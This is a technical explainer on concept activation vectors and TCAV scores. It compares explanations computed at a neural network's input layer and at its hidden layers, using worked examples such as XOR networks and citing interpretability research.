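# Concept-based explanations at the input layer and in hidden layers of a neural network

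## What is a concept vector, and what does choosing a layer mean?

A concept activation vector, or concept vector, is a direction in the numbers inside a neural network that stands for something a person can name, such as "striped" or "red". Researchers use these vectors to test whether a network's decisions depend on the named thing. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and a procedure for using it, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which gives one number for a whole class of pictures, such as zebras. A common alternative, the saliency map, gives each pixel of one picture a weight. It shows where the influential pixels of a zebra photograph lie, but a person would have to look through many such maps before concluding anything about stripes, or about zebras as a class.

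Fitting a concept vector requires first choosing a layer of the network, anywhere from the raw pixels to the last layer before the output. The choice matters because scores from different layers can contradict one another.

### Cutting the network at a layer

A neural network computes its output in a chain of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has set, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list on. The list that a layer puts out for a given input is that layer's activations. One can cut the chain after any layer l and write the network f as two functions, one applied after the other:

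f(x) = h_l(g_l(x))

The lower part, g_l, turns an input x into the activations at layer l. The upper part, h_l, turns those activations into class scores, the raw numbers that the network then converts into probabilities. When only one class is discussed, h_l means that class's score.

If layer l outputs m numbers, every input becomes a point in an m-dimensional space, and a concept vector is an arrow in that space. These spaces are large. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) count 100,352 activations after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and more than a million in the last layer of a recent classifier.

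Layer 0 is the raw input, so g_0 leaves x unchanged and h_0 is the entire network. A concept vector at layer 0 is a direction in pixel space, or in the columns of a table. This is mathematically valid, and *Concept Gradient* (2022) defines the concept vector and the gradient directly on x. By convention, though, people choose a later layer. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, Li tells the reader to choose a hidden layer, meaning one between input and output. Even the lowest layer in an experiment may come after one set of learned weights. For a table of census data, the lowest layer at which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports results is the network's input projection, which has already transformed the columns.

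### From striped photographs to a score

Suppose an image classifier has a class "zebra" and no class "striped", and an analyst wants to know whether stripes push it towards "zebra".

The analyst first gathers a probe set of photographs, some of striped things and some chosen at random. Neither group has to come from the network's training data. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses 120 striped images and draws the random ones from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept and still got a sensible result for the class "dumbbell", for which the concept "arms" mattered most.

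Next the analyst runs both sets of photographs through g_l, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier computes w·a + b for activations a and labels the photograph "striped" when the result is positive, so its boundary is flat. The concept vector v_l is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. The classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs measures the concept's linear readability at that layer.

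The third step brings in the zebras. For one zebra photograph x, the concept sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra score changes when its activations move a tiny distance ε along the concept vector:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h_l(g_l(x) + ε v_l) − h_l(g_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_l(g_l(x)) · v_l

The gradient ∇h_l gives the rate at which the zebra score changes with each activation separately. Suppose there are two activations, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1). The sensitivity is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The sign depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. The step changes the activations, not the photograph, and the new activations may not match those of any real photograph.

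The TCAV score is then the share of zebra photographs with positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

A TCAV score of 0.8 means that for 80% of the zebra photographs, a small step along the striped direction raises the zebra score. The size of the increase doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts the same as one of 100. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* module therefore also offers a magnitude version, which divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. Counting only signs also makes the score less stable. In the census-data network, larger probe sets steadied the concept vector and the sensitivities at the first hidden layer, but the TCAV score could stay noisy. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* attributes this to the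 score adding up signs instead of magnitudes.

Any two sets of photographs will yield a vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues test whether a concept's score is meaningful. They refit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time, and then use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a high score for "dotted" on the zebra class at one layer failed this test. Later users often choose a different baseline. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fit a second group of vectors to pairs of random sets and test whether the concept's scores differ on average from the scores of those random vectors, using 30 vectors per concept and a threshold of p < 0.01. The random vectors' scores often average close to 0.5, so the two tests will tend to agree, but the second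 does not assume a baseline of 0.5.

### Two ways of fitting the direction

The arrow perpendicular to a classifier's boundary is a classifier-normal vector. Its exact form depends on the classifier. Most users take a support vector machine, but ridge regression has the simplest formula. Let a_i be the activations of the i-th probe example, and let t_i be +1 if the example shows the concept and −1 if it does not. Then

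(w, b) = the values that minimise Σ_i (t_i − w·a_i − b)² + λ‖w‖², and v_l = w / ‖w‖

where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The alternative needs no classifier. A mean-difference vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

v_l = (1/n₊) Σ a_i (examples with the concept) − (1/n₋) Σ a_i (examples without it)

with n₊ and n₋ the sizes of the two piles, and again scaled to length 1 where that matters. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, already recommended it because it gave steadier TCAV scores. FastCAV measures from the average of all examples to the average of the concept examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that this is the same direction with a shorter arrow.

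The two kinds of vector can point in very different directions. To separate the piles as well as possible, a classifier can use activations unrelated to the concept to cancel noise in the related ones. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that Schmalwasser and colleagues use to connect the two approaches, shows this effect. The normal to its boundary is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and Σ describes how activations vary together within a pile.

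The mean-difference vector and the classifier-normal vector can give sensitivities of opposite sign for the same network, layer and photographs. In a layer with two activations, suppose striped photographs average 1 higher than random ones on the first activation and no higher on the second. The mean-difference vector is then (1, 0). If both activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each set of photographs, the classifier-normal vector from a linear discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the second activation removes noise that the two share. If the zebra score has gradient (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 with the mean-difference vector and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 with the classifier-normal vector (before scaling to unit length).

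When the activations vary independently and equally within each set of examples, Σ affects only length, so the directions are the same. Schnoor and colleagues show that the directions also converge for ridge regression as λ becomes large.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared mean-difference vectors with classifier-normal vectors on images into which a concept could be inserted, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph. Pairs of images with and without the concept provided a true concept direction for comparison. At all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, on three datasets, mean-difference vectors lay closer to the true direction, while classifier-normal vectors separated the examples better. The test probably favours mean-difference vectors somewhat, since a comparison of paired images is itself a difference of activations. Still, closeness to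 the true direction seems the right criterion for a sensitivity, which measures what happens when the concept is added.

Both formulas depend on which examples are chosen for the pile without the concept. The mean-difference vector depends on this pile as much as on the concept pile, which Schnoor and colleagues think earlier work largely overlooked. Nicolson and colleagues encountered the problem in a network that detects melanoma. Their classifiers for medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy when the negative pile held random images, compared with 60–75% when it held images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

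### The claim about hidden layers

At layer 0, the mean-difference vector for "striped" is the average striped photograph minus the average random photograph. It depends only on the probe set, so it is the same for a network that sorts animals, one that sorts furniture and one with random weights. At a hidden layer, the vector is computed from g_l(x), so it also depends on the weights the network learned in training.

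This leads to an appealing argument that a hidden-layer concept vector is more meaningful than an input-layer one. Learned weights shape the hidden-layer vector, whereas the input-layer vector is fitted to raw data alone and so, the argument goes, carries information about the data but little about the network.

In practice, researchers also tend to choose later layers, for related reasons. Nicolson and colleagues focus on layers near the end of their larger network, reasoning that earlier activations may carry more information irrelevant to the prediction and that later ones can represent more complex concepts. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023), which studies a network that detects machine faults from vibration signals, always uses the layer just before the output because concepts tend to separate better there. Li warns that TCAV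 may fail on shallow networks because they lack deep layers. Pahde and colleagues, however, hold that the best layer depends on the concept, since colours and edges appear early and more abstract concepts appear late.

These reasons concern what the activations contain, while the claim concerns where the vector came from. The claim also leaves out the gradient. A concept sensitivity is computed from both the vector and the gradient, and at layer 0 the gradient runs through the entire network. The sensitivity therefore depends on training even if the input-layer vector does not. Whether the vector's origin makes the explanation better still needs to be tested.

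### What "informative" can mean

The choice of layer also depends on the goal. One goal is to find a layer where the concept is readable, meaning that a linear classifier can detect it from the activations. Another is to find a layer where moving the activations along the concept vector changes the class score. A third is a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the network uses to reach its output.

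A classifier can detect a concept perfectly from a layer's activations even when the output does not depend on that concept. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and the second is 1 for pictures with a mane and 0 for others. Suppose also that manes are equally common among the striped and unstriped pictures in the probe set, and that the zebra score is 3 times the second activation. A classifier for stripes is then always right, and the concept vector is (1, 0). The gradient of the zebra score is (0, 3), so the sensitivity to stripes is 0 for every picture. The TCAV score is also 0 because no sensitivity is positive, and an analyst who saw only the TCAV score might wrongly conclude that stripes lower the zebra score.

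Classifier accuracy therefore supports a conclusion only when it is low. Kim's successors treat a failure to separate the concept examples from the others as a sign that the network has not learned the concept well. High accuracy is weaker evidence that the network has learned and uses the concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), explains that in probing, the closely related practice of training classifiers on activations, the classifier is trained separately from the network and may pick up a correlation that the network does not use.

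Real networks can also make little use of something plainly present in their input. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, both the test results and the TCAV scores suggested that every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the network trained only with correct captions.

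Even when the output responds to a concept vector, the explanation may not be faithful. Nicolson and colleagues built a set of artificial images in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise "striped triangles", among other classes. The TCAV score for "red" was high for this class, although colour plays no part in it. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on redness. The vector fitted to red examples pointed partly towards triangles, so the high score reflected shape rather than colour.

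## Which of the network's weights does an explanation depend on at each layer?

In a concept sensitivity, the concept vector depends on the weights up to the chosen layer, and the gradient depends mainly on the weights after it, so the argument for hidden layers must be checked against both sets of weights.

### Lower weights shape the vector, upper weights the gradient

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, added constants b₁ and b₂, and a non-linear function φ. Its class score is a weighted sum of the last activations:

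a₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁)

a₂ = φ(W₂a₁ + b₂)

f(x) = u·a₂ + c

To fit the concept vector v₁ at layer 1, the analyst needs only the values of a₁ for the probe photographs, which depend on W₁ and b₁. Replacing W₂ and u with random numbers would not change v₁. The concept vector at layer 2 depends on both W₁ and W₂, and the one at layer 0 depends on no weights.

The gradient comes from the chain rule, which multiplies together the effects of all the layers between the cut and the output:

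∇h₀ = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ u

∇h₁ = W₂ᵀ D₂ u

∇h₂ = u

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the slope of φ at each unit for the photograph being explained. With the common choice φ(z) = max(0, z), called ReLU, the slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

W₁ is not a factor in ∇h₁, but it still has an indirect effect, because Kim and colleagues evaluate the gradient at the zebra photograph's own activations. W₁ helps to set those activations, which determine which units of layer 2 are active and so determine D₂. At layer 2 even this indirect effect disappears, because the gradient is u for every photograph. Leaving out the added constants, the weights divide as follows:

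| Layer | Weights in the concept vector | Weights that are factors in the gradient | Lower weights that affect the gradient indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | none | W₁, W₂, u | none exist |
| 1 | W₁ | W₂, u | W₁ |
| 2 (penultimate) | W₁, W₂ | u | none |

Every row contains W₁, W₂ and u, so the sensitivity and the TCAV score depend on the whole network at every layer. The claim that hidden layers reflect learned weights and the input layer does not is therefore true for the concept vector, but not for these two quantities.

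Suppose a network has two inputs, and its hidden layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3, with no non-linear function. Its output weights are (1, −0.5), so the gradient at the input is (1, −1.5). If the mean-difference vector at the input is (1, 1), the sensitivity there is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In the hidden layer, the vector is (1, 3) and the gradient is (1, −0.5), which also gives −0.5. If training had produced a weight of 1 instead of 3, the gradient at the input would be (1, −0.5) and the vector in the hidden layer would be (1, 1). The input vector and the hidden-layer gradient would stay the same, and both sensitivities would rise to 0.5. The learned weight therefore has the same effect on the sensitivity in both layers, through the gradient at the input and through the vector in the hidden layer.

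Nicolson and colleagues rely on this division to test whether a network treats a concept differently on the left and right of an image. For the scores to differ, the concept's position must affect the activations, and therefore the vector. The upper layers must also treat activations from different positions differently, which affects the gradient. The researchers trained a network on artificial images with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", and fitted separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For that class, TCAV scores were high for "striped left", but the scores for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

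According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), an explanation should depend strongly on the network, so it should change noticeably as one gradually replaces the trained weights with random ones. An input-layer concept vector fails this test because it never changes. The input-layer sensitivity is more likely to pass, because its gradient is the pixel gradient behind the simplest saliency maps, which the textbook lists among the methods that pass. However, Kim and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps from randomised networks looked similar to those from the trained network. The sources may differ because "saliency map" covers several methods. Even when a formula includes every weight, its result may not change much when the weights do.

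### With mean-difference vectors, an affine layer changes nothing

The two sensitivities in the invented network agreed because its hidden layer was affine, which means it multiplied its inputs by weights and added constants (here zero) without a non-linear step. They agree for any affine layer a = Wx + b.

Let x̄₊ be the average input with the concept and x̄₋ the average without it, so that v₀ = x̄₊ − x̄₋. The average of the activations is the activation of the average input, and b cancels:

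v₁ = (Wx̄₊ + b) − (Wx̄₋ + b) = W(x̄₊ − x̄₋) = Wv₀

Write the network as f(x) = h(Wx + b), where h is everything above the layer. The chain rule gives

∇ₓf = Wᵀ∇ₐh

and the input-layer sensitivity is then

∇ₓf · v₀ = (Wᵀ∇ₐh) · v₀ = ∇ₐh · (Wv₀) = ∇ₐh · v₁

which is the hidden-layer sensitivity. The equality holds for every photograph, for a matrix W of any shape, and however non-linear h may be. Scaling the vectors to length 1 multiplies all the sensitivities at a layer by the same positive number, so their signs and the TCAV score do not change. If W removes the concept direction altogether, then Wv₀ = 0 and both sensitivities are zero before any scaling.

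In an affine layer, the concept vector fully reflects the learned weights W, but this does not improve the explanation. The same is true of several affine steps in a row. Convolutions and average pooling are affine, and so is batch normalisation after training, when it only rescales and shifts activations by fixed amounts. With mean-difference vectors, the TCAV score is the same before and after a convolution, provided the second score is computed before the non-linear function is applied. Any gain from moving to a hidden layer must therefore come from non-linearity.

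A one-pixel example shows how such a gain can arise. Let x be the brightness of the pixel relative to mid-grey. Suppose x is −2 or 2 in striped photographs and −1 or 1 in the others, with both values equally common in each case. Both kinds of photograph average 0, so the mean-difference vector and the sensitivity at the input are zero for any network. A ReLU unit that receives x outputs 0 or 2 for striped photographs and 0 or 1 for the others. These outputs average 1 and 0.5, so the hidden-layer vector is 0.5. If the class score equals the unit's output, the hidden-layer sensitivity is also 0.5, and the score does average 0.5 higher on striped photographs. The hidden layer gives the better explanation here, but training has contributed nothing to it. The unit's weight is 1, and the ReLU turns a difference in spread into a difference in average. The best-known task of this general kind is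 XOR, where the answer depends on whether two inputs differ.

Because the network is non-linear, the choice of layer also determines which photographs the lower weights act on. At the input, these weights affect the sensitivity through the slopes D₁ at one zebra photograph, whereas in the hidden layer they affect it mainly through the average response to the probe photographs. If a unit in layer 1 is inactive for a particular zebra, its slope is 0, so it contributes nothing to the input-layer sensitivity for that photograph. But it may respond strongly to the striped probe photographs and so form a large part of v₁, in which case it can contribute a great deal to the hidden-layer sensitivity. The input-layer sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny change to this zebra's pixels, while the hidden-layer sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny change to its activations in a direction learned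 from other photographs.

Nicolson and colleagues prove a related result for steps of a fixed size. Suppose a step along a vector in one layer has exactly the same effect, for every input, as a step along a vector in a later layer. If the map between the layers is smooth, it must then be the sum of a linear function, a constant, and a function that repeats exactly after each step along the earlier vector. They think a network is unlikely to contain a repeating function whose period happens to match a concept vector. Their condition is stricter than agreement between TCAV scores, which requires only that the sensitivities in the two layers have the same signs. Two layers can therefore fail the condition because the map between them is non-linear, yet still have the same TCAV scores.

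### Classifier-normal vectors can change sign at an affine layer

The proof depends on v₁ = Wv₀, which classifier-normal vectors generally do not satisfy. The invented network shows how much this can matter. Its weights are still 1 and 3, the mean difference is still (1, 1) and the output weights are still (1, −0.5). We also assume that, within each set of photographs, the two inputs vary independently with variance 1.

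As before, the linear discriminant's vector is Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference. At the input, Σ is the identity matrix, so the vector equals the mean difference, (1, 1). In the hidden layer, the mean difference is (1, 3) and the second activation's variance has grown from 1 to 9. Dividing each entry of the mean difference by the variance of its activation gives (1, 3/9), or (1, 1/3).

| | Input layer | Hidden layer |
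|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Mean-difference vector | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Its sensitivity | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear-discriminant vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1/3) |
| Its sensitivity | −0.5 | +0.83 |

With the linear-discriminant vector, the directional derivative changes from negative at the input to positive in the hidden layer, although the network and the photographs are the same. The gradient at each layer is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score goes from 0 to 1, the largest disagreement possible.

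The network computes f(x) = x₁ − 1.5x₂. Adding the concept raises both inputs by 1 on average, which lowers the score by 0.5. The hidden-layer step (1, 1/3) corresponds to an input change of (1, 1/9), in which the second input barely changes. That change raises the score by 0.83, but the average photograph with the concept differs from the average one without it by (1, 1). The hidden layer, whose vector reflects the learned weights, therefore gives the misleading answer in this example.

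The input classifier uses x₁ + x₂, and the hidden-layer classifier uses a₁ + a₂/3, which is also x₁ + x₂. With matching thresholds, they label every photograph identically, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal a difference between the two layers' explanations. To keep the same labels after an invertible layer W, a classifier's weights must change from w₀ to (Wᵀ)⁻¹w₀, whereas a mean difference changes from v₀ to Wv₀. The two rules give the same direction for every starting vector only if W rotates or reflects the space and stretches it equally in all directions.

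Pahde and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Multiplying an activation by some factor divides the classifier's weight on it by that factor and multiplies the matching entry of the mean-difference vector by the same factor. The tripled second activation in the example follows this rule exactly.

The problem also affects ordinary ReLU networks. Tripling the weights and the constant going into a ReLU unit and dividing the weights coming out of it by three doesn't change the network's output for any input. The unit's entry in the mean-difference vector triples and its gradient falls to a third, so its contribution to the sensitivity stays the same. With a linear discriminant or unpenalised logistic regression, the entry and the gradient both fall to a third, so the contribution falls to a ninth. Two networks that compute the same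 function can therefore produce hidden-layer scores on opposite sides of 0.5.

Penalties on the classifier's weights are another source of disagreement. Suppose the analyst uses ridge regression on a large probe set, with equal numbers of photographs in each set. If λ is the penalty per photograph, the hidden-layer vector in the example is proportional to (1/(1 + λ), 3/(9 + λ)). The sensitivity is positive for λ below 15 and negative above it. The usual ridge formula sums the errors over all photographs, so for a probe set of 100 photographs the sign changes at a total penalty of 1,500. At the input, the vector points along (1, 1) and the sensitivity is negative for every λ.

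More probe photographs would not remove the flip, since the calculation already uses exact averages and variances. A smoother score would not remove it either. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each photograph's yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity close to zero then counts as about half a vote, so small errors in the vector no longer turn a 0 into a 1. In the example, with α = 1 and the vectors at the lengths given, the votes are 0.31 at the input and 0.80 in the hidden layer. They still fall on opposite sides of one half because the vectors point in different directions, however precisely the analyst estimates them.

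Rescaling the activations helps in some cases. If the analyst divides each activation by its standard deviation within a set, fits the discriminant to the results, and takes the gradient with respect to the rescaled activations, the sensitivity in the example returns to −0.5. Pahde and colleagues note that users commonly skip such normalisation. However, most layers also mix their inputs, which creates correlations that rescaling each activation separately does not remove. If the analyst removes these correlations too, and then expresses the discriminant's direction as a step in the original activations, the result is the mean-difference vector again. For comparisons between layers, it is simpler to use that vector from the start.

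The sign-flip example shows that a change in explanation between layers is not by itself evidence that the network has processed the concept further. It does not show that classifier-normal vectors always work better at the input, because input noise can also be uneven or correlated, and a hidden layer may happen to even it out.

### Random weights shape hidden-layer vectors too

The argument for hidden layers goes from "reflects the network's weights" to "reflects what the network has learned", but an untrained network also has weights, and its hidden-layer concept vectors depend on them just as fully. If an affine layer has a random matrix W, then v₁ = Wv₀ changes with each draw of W, but those changes contain no information about training.

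A linear classifier can recover a concept very accurately even from activations produced by random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They draw two numbers at random, pass them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and feed the results to a small ReLU network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear model can recover the original two numbers almost perfectly from the network's activations, whether or not the network has been trained. This works because a weighted sum of enough random non-linear functions can closely approximate almost any smooth quantity.

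Predicting the activations from the two numbers distinguishes trained from random networks more clearly than predicting the numbers from the activations. At 1,024 hidden units, the two numbers explain about 20% of the variation in the activations of the random network, 78% in a trained one, and 99% in one trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The linear readout is essentially perfect in all three. Kutluozen and colleagues also applied their tests to six pretrained image networks and found more structure than random features would give, but much less than in the best simulated case. They treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient to show that a layer is organised mainly along the chosen concepts. A concept that the network encodes along a curve can score low even if the network represents it faithfully.

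*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) makes a similar comparison outside simulation, using a network with 2.9 million parameters that generates molecules. The study fits linear models to predict physical and chemical properties from the network's activations, then repeats the procedure on the same 32,054 molecules with an untrained copy of the network as a control. The linear models predict the properties almost as well from the untrained copy's activations. However, only the trained network generates high-reward molecules that chemists could synthesise, so training changed the network in ways that the linear models missed.

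These comparisons concern linear readability, and two networks with equal readability can still have different concept vectors and different sensitivities. They do show that neither a vector's dependence on the network's weights nor high classifier accuracy is enough to establish that the vector reflects learning. To support that claim, an analyst must at least compare the layer with the same layer of an untrained network.

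A useful explanation also does not require a concept vector that depends on trained weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* mentions that an image network with random convolutional layers and a trained linear layer on top performs better than chance. In such a network, the only weights that affect the concept vector at any convolutional layer are random. The trained weights affect the sensitivity through the gradient, as they do at the input layer, and the sensitivity can still correctly indicate whether a concept raises the class score.

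## What does the XOR task show about input and hidden layers?

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the standard small example of a task that needs a non-linear step, and it is simple enough to work out every concept vector and sensitivity by hand.

The four possible inputs are the corners of a square. The two that should give 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0), sit at opposite corners, and so do the two that should give 0. No straight line separates the pairs. If one did, some score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would be positive for both inputs in the first pair and negative for both in the second. But the scores in each pair add up to the same quantity, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and negative. A line can classify at most three corners correctly. For example, x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 gets only (1, 1) wrong.

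According to a textbook chapter called *The XOR Problem*, a line can separate the inputs that give 0 from those that give 1 for 14 of the 16 possible functions of two bits, all except XOR and its opposite. A neural network therefore needs at least one hidden layer to compute XOR on bits, a result for which *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) cites Minsky and Papert (1969).

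### Two concepts, two opposite results

Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | y | Gradient of y at the input layer | Gradient of y in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | (1, 1) |

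The output equals |x₁ − x₂|, which has a kink wherever the two inputs are equal, so the gradient at the input does not exist at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Software usually sets it to zero there. The class of interest is "XOR gives 1", so the TCAV scores below count only (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the gradient exists.

Take two concepts, "the bits differ" and "x₁ is on", and use all four inputs as the probe set for each.

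| | "The bits differ", input layer | "The bits differ", hidden layer | "x₁ is on", input layer | "x₁ is on", hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the concept | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, ½) | (½, 0) |
| Average without it | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | (0, ½) | (0, ½) |
| Mean-difference vector | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (½, −½) |
| Sensitivity at (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity at (1, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
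| TCAV score | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The input layer provides no vector for the concept "the bits differ". Classifier-normal vectors don't help, because Kim and colleagues' method relies on a separating plane, and none exists here. A support vector machine, ridge regression or logistic regression, each with a penalty on large weights, still returns a result, but with a weight of exactly zero on both inputs. If each corner's score is multiplied by its correct label, +1 or −1, the four products add up to zero for every possible line. Any gain on some corners is therefore cancelled by losses on others, and because these classifiers penalize errors more heavily than they reward successes, zero weights are optimal.

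In practice the vector would rarely be exactly zero, since probe sets are uneven. If the concept set has 51 copies of (0, 1) and 49 of (1, 0), the mean difference is (−0.01, 0.01). Scaling it to length 1 gives (−0.71, 0.71), a vector that comes entirely from sampling error. Its sensitivities are +1.41 at (0, 1) and −1.41 at (1, 0), so the TCAV score is ½. Every concept at this input layer must score either ½ or 0, because the gradients at the two inputs are exact opposites, and any vector with a positive sensitivity at one has a negative sensitivity at the other.

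TCAV works much better at the hidden layer than at the input. The hidden layer's concept vector is parallel to the output weights, the sensitivity is +1 for every input, and the TCAV score is 1. This result supports using hidden layers, because the concept is not linearly separable in the input, but the learned non-linear step turns it into a direction in the hidden layer.

The case is also circular, since the concept is the label. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so the sensitivity to a mean-difference vector is the average output with the concept minus the average output without it, here 1 − 0. Any network of this form that gets XOR right will have a positive sensitivity to "the bits differ", however it does so. *The XOR Problem* solves the task differently, with one hidden unit for "at least one bit is on" and another for "not both bits are on". Its hidden layer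 maps the inputs to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The mean-difference vector is again (½, ½) and the final unit again weights both activations by 1, so the sensitivity of the sum going into that unit is again +1, and the two different mechanisms get the same explanation.

Even the direction's name is partly the analyst's choice. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) shows that a ReLU network with two hidden units solves XOR by joining two separate regions into one stripe, which gives wrong answers beyond the range of the training data. The network above has such a stripe along the line x₁ = x₂. If "on" means anything above ½, both inputs are on at (3, 1), so XOR should be 0, but y is 2. The direction (½, ½) represents the distance between the two inputs, which matches "the bits differ" only at the four corners where the analyst fitted it.

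### When the concept is an ingredient of the answer

The result reverses for "x₁ is on". Switching x₁ on raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 when x₂ is on. The input-layer sensitivities have the same signs, +1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), so they correctly show that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. The TCAV score does not show this dependence. It is ½, which corresponds to no effect in Kim and colleagues' significance test, so an analyst who read only the score would conclude that x₁ did not matter.

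The hidden layer loses information about x₁ before any averaging. It maps the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point, although x₁ is off in one and on in the other, so no classifier, linear or not, can get both right. The sensitivity is 0 for every input. This is correct as a statement about averages, since y averages ½ whether x₁ is on or off, but it doesn't mean that the network ignores x₁, which it needs to compute XOR.

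Both failures disappear if the analyst holds the other bit fixed when choosing the probe set. With x₂ off, the analyst compares (1, 0) with (0, 0). The hidden-layer vector for "x₁ is on" is (1, 0), and the sensitivity is +1. With x₂ on, the analyst compares (1, 1) with (0, 1). The vector is (0, −1), and the sensitivity is −1, as it should be. Fixing x₂ also corrects the result for "the bits differ" at the input layer. The vector is (1, 0) with x₂ off and (−1, 0) with x₂ on, and the sensitivity is +1 at both inputs in the class.

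The input layer contains the information needed to explain XOR, but a single vector fitted to the pooled examples cannot represent it. Splitting the probe set or using a nonlinear concept model avoids this limit. Splitting is easy with two bits, but an analyst working with photographs would need to know which other concept to hold fixed.

### Trained XOR networks

Few people seem to have tried concept vectors on XOR, and no peer-reviewed study appears to compare input and hidden layers on this task. The closest work is *TCAV-Implementation*, a small software project by stevenbischoff that implements TCAV in a notebook named after XOR to study the method's strengths and limits. Its public summary gives no scores for either layer.

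A check is still possible using published weights. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained XOR networks with two hidden units and listed the weights of several solutions. Their units use the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, instead of ReLU. They found one solution by backpropagation, the usual training method, and others by random search, which changes the weights at random and keeps each change that reduces the error. The table gives mean-difference vectors and sensitivities computed from the weights of the backpropagation solution and one random-search solution, with the score taken before the final sigmoid.

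| | Backpropagation | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that nearly coincide in the hidden layer | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Hidden vector for "the bits differ" | (−0.43, 0.34) | (0.42, 0.43) |
| Its sensitivity | +6.6 | +7.2 |
| Hidden vector for "x₁ is on" | (−0.46, −0.45) | (−0.44, 0.45) |
| Its sensitivity | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The random-search network is a smooth version of the one worked out above, with one unit for each of the two inputs that should give 1. The other network has a unit that is on only when both bits are off and another that is off only when both are on. The two networks compute the same function, but their hidden vectors have little in common. A hidden-layer vector reflects learned weights, but which weights a network learns depends partly on chance. Yang and colleagues also found that weights kept drifting long after the error had become negligible.

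The sensitivities match the hand calculation, except that the sensitivity to "x₁ is on" is slightly positive in both trained networks instead of 0. The gradient in this layer is the same for every input up to a positive factor, so this sensitivity is positive for every input and the TCAV score is 1, the same as for "the bits differ". The magnitude version of the score would also be 1, since no sensitivity is negative. Only the raw sensitivities, 0.19 for "x₁ is on" and 7.2 for "the bits differ", show that the network is much less sensitive to the first concept.

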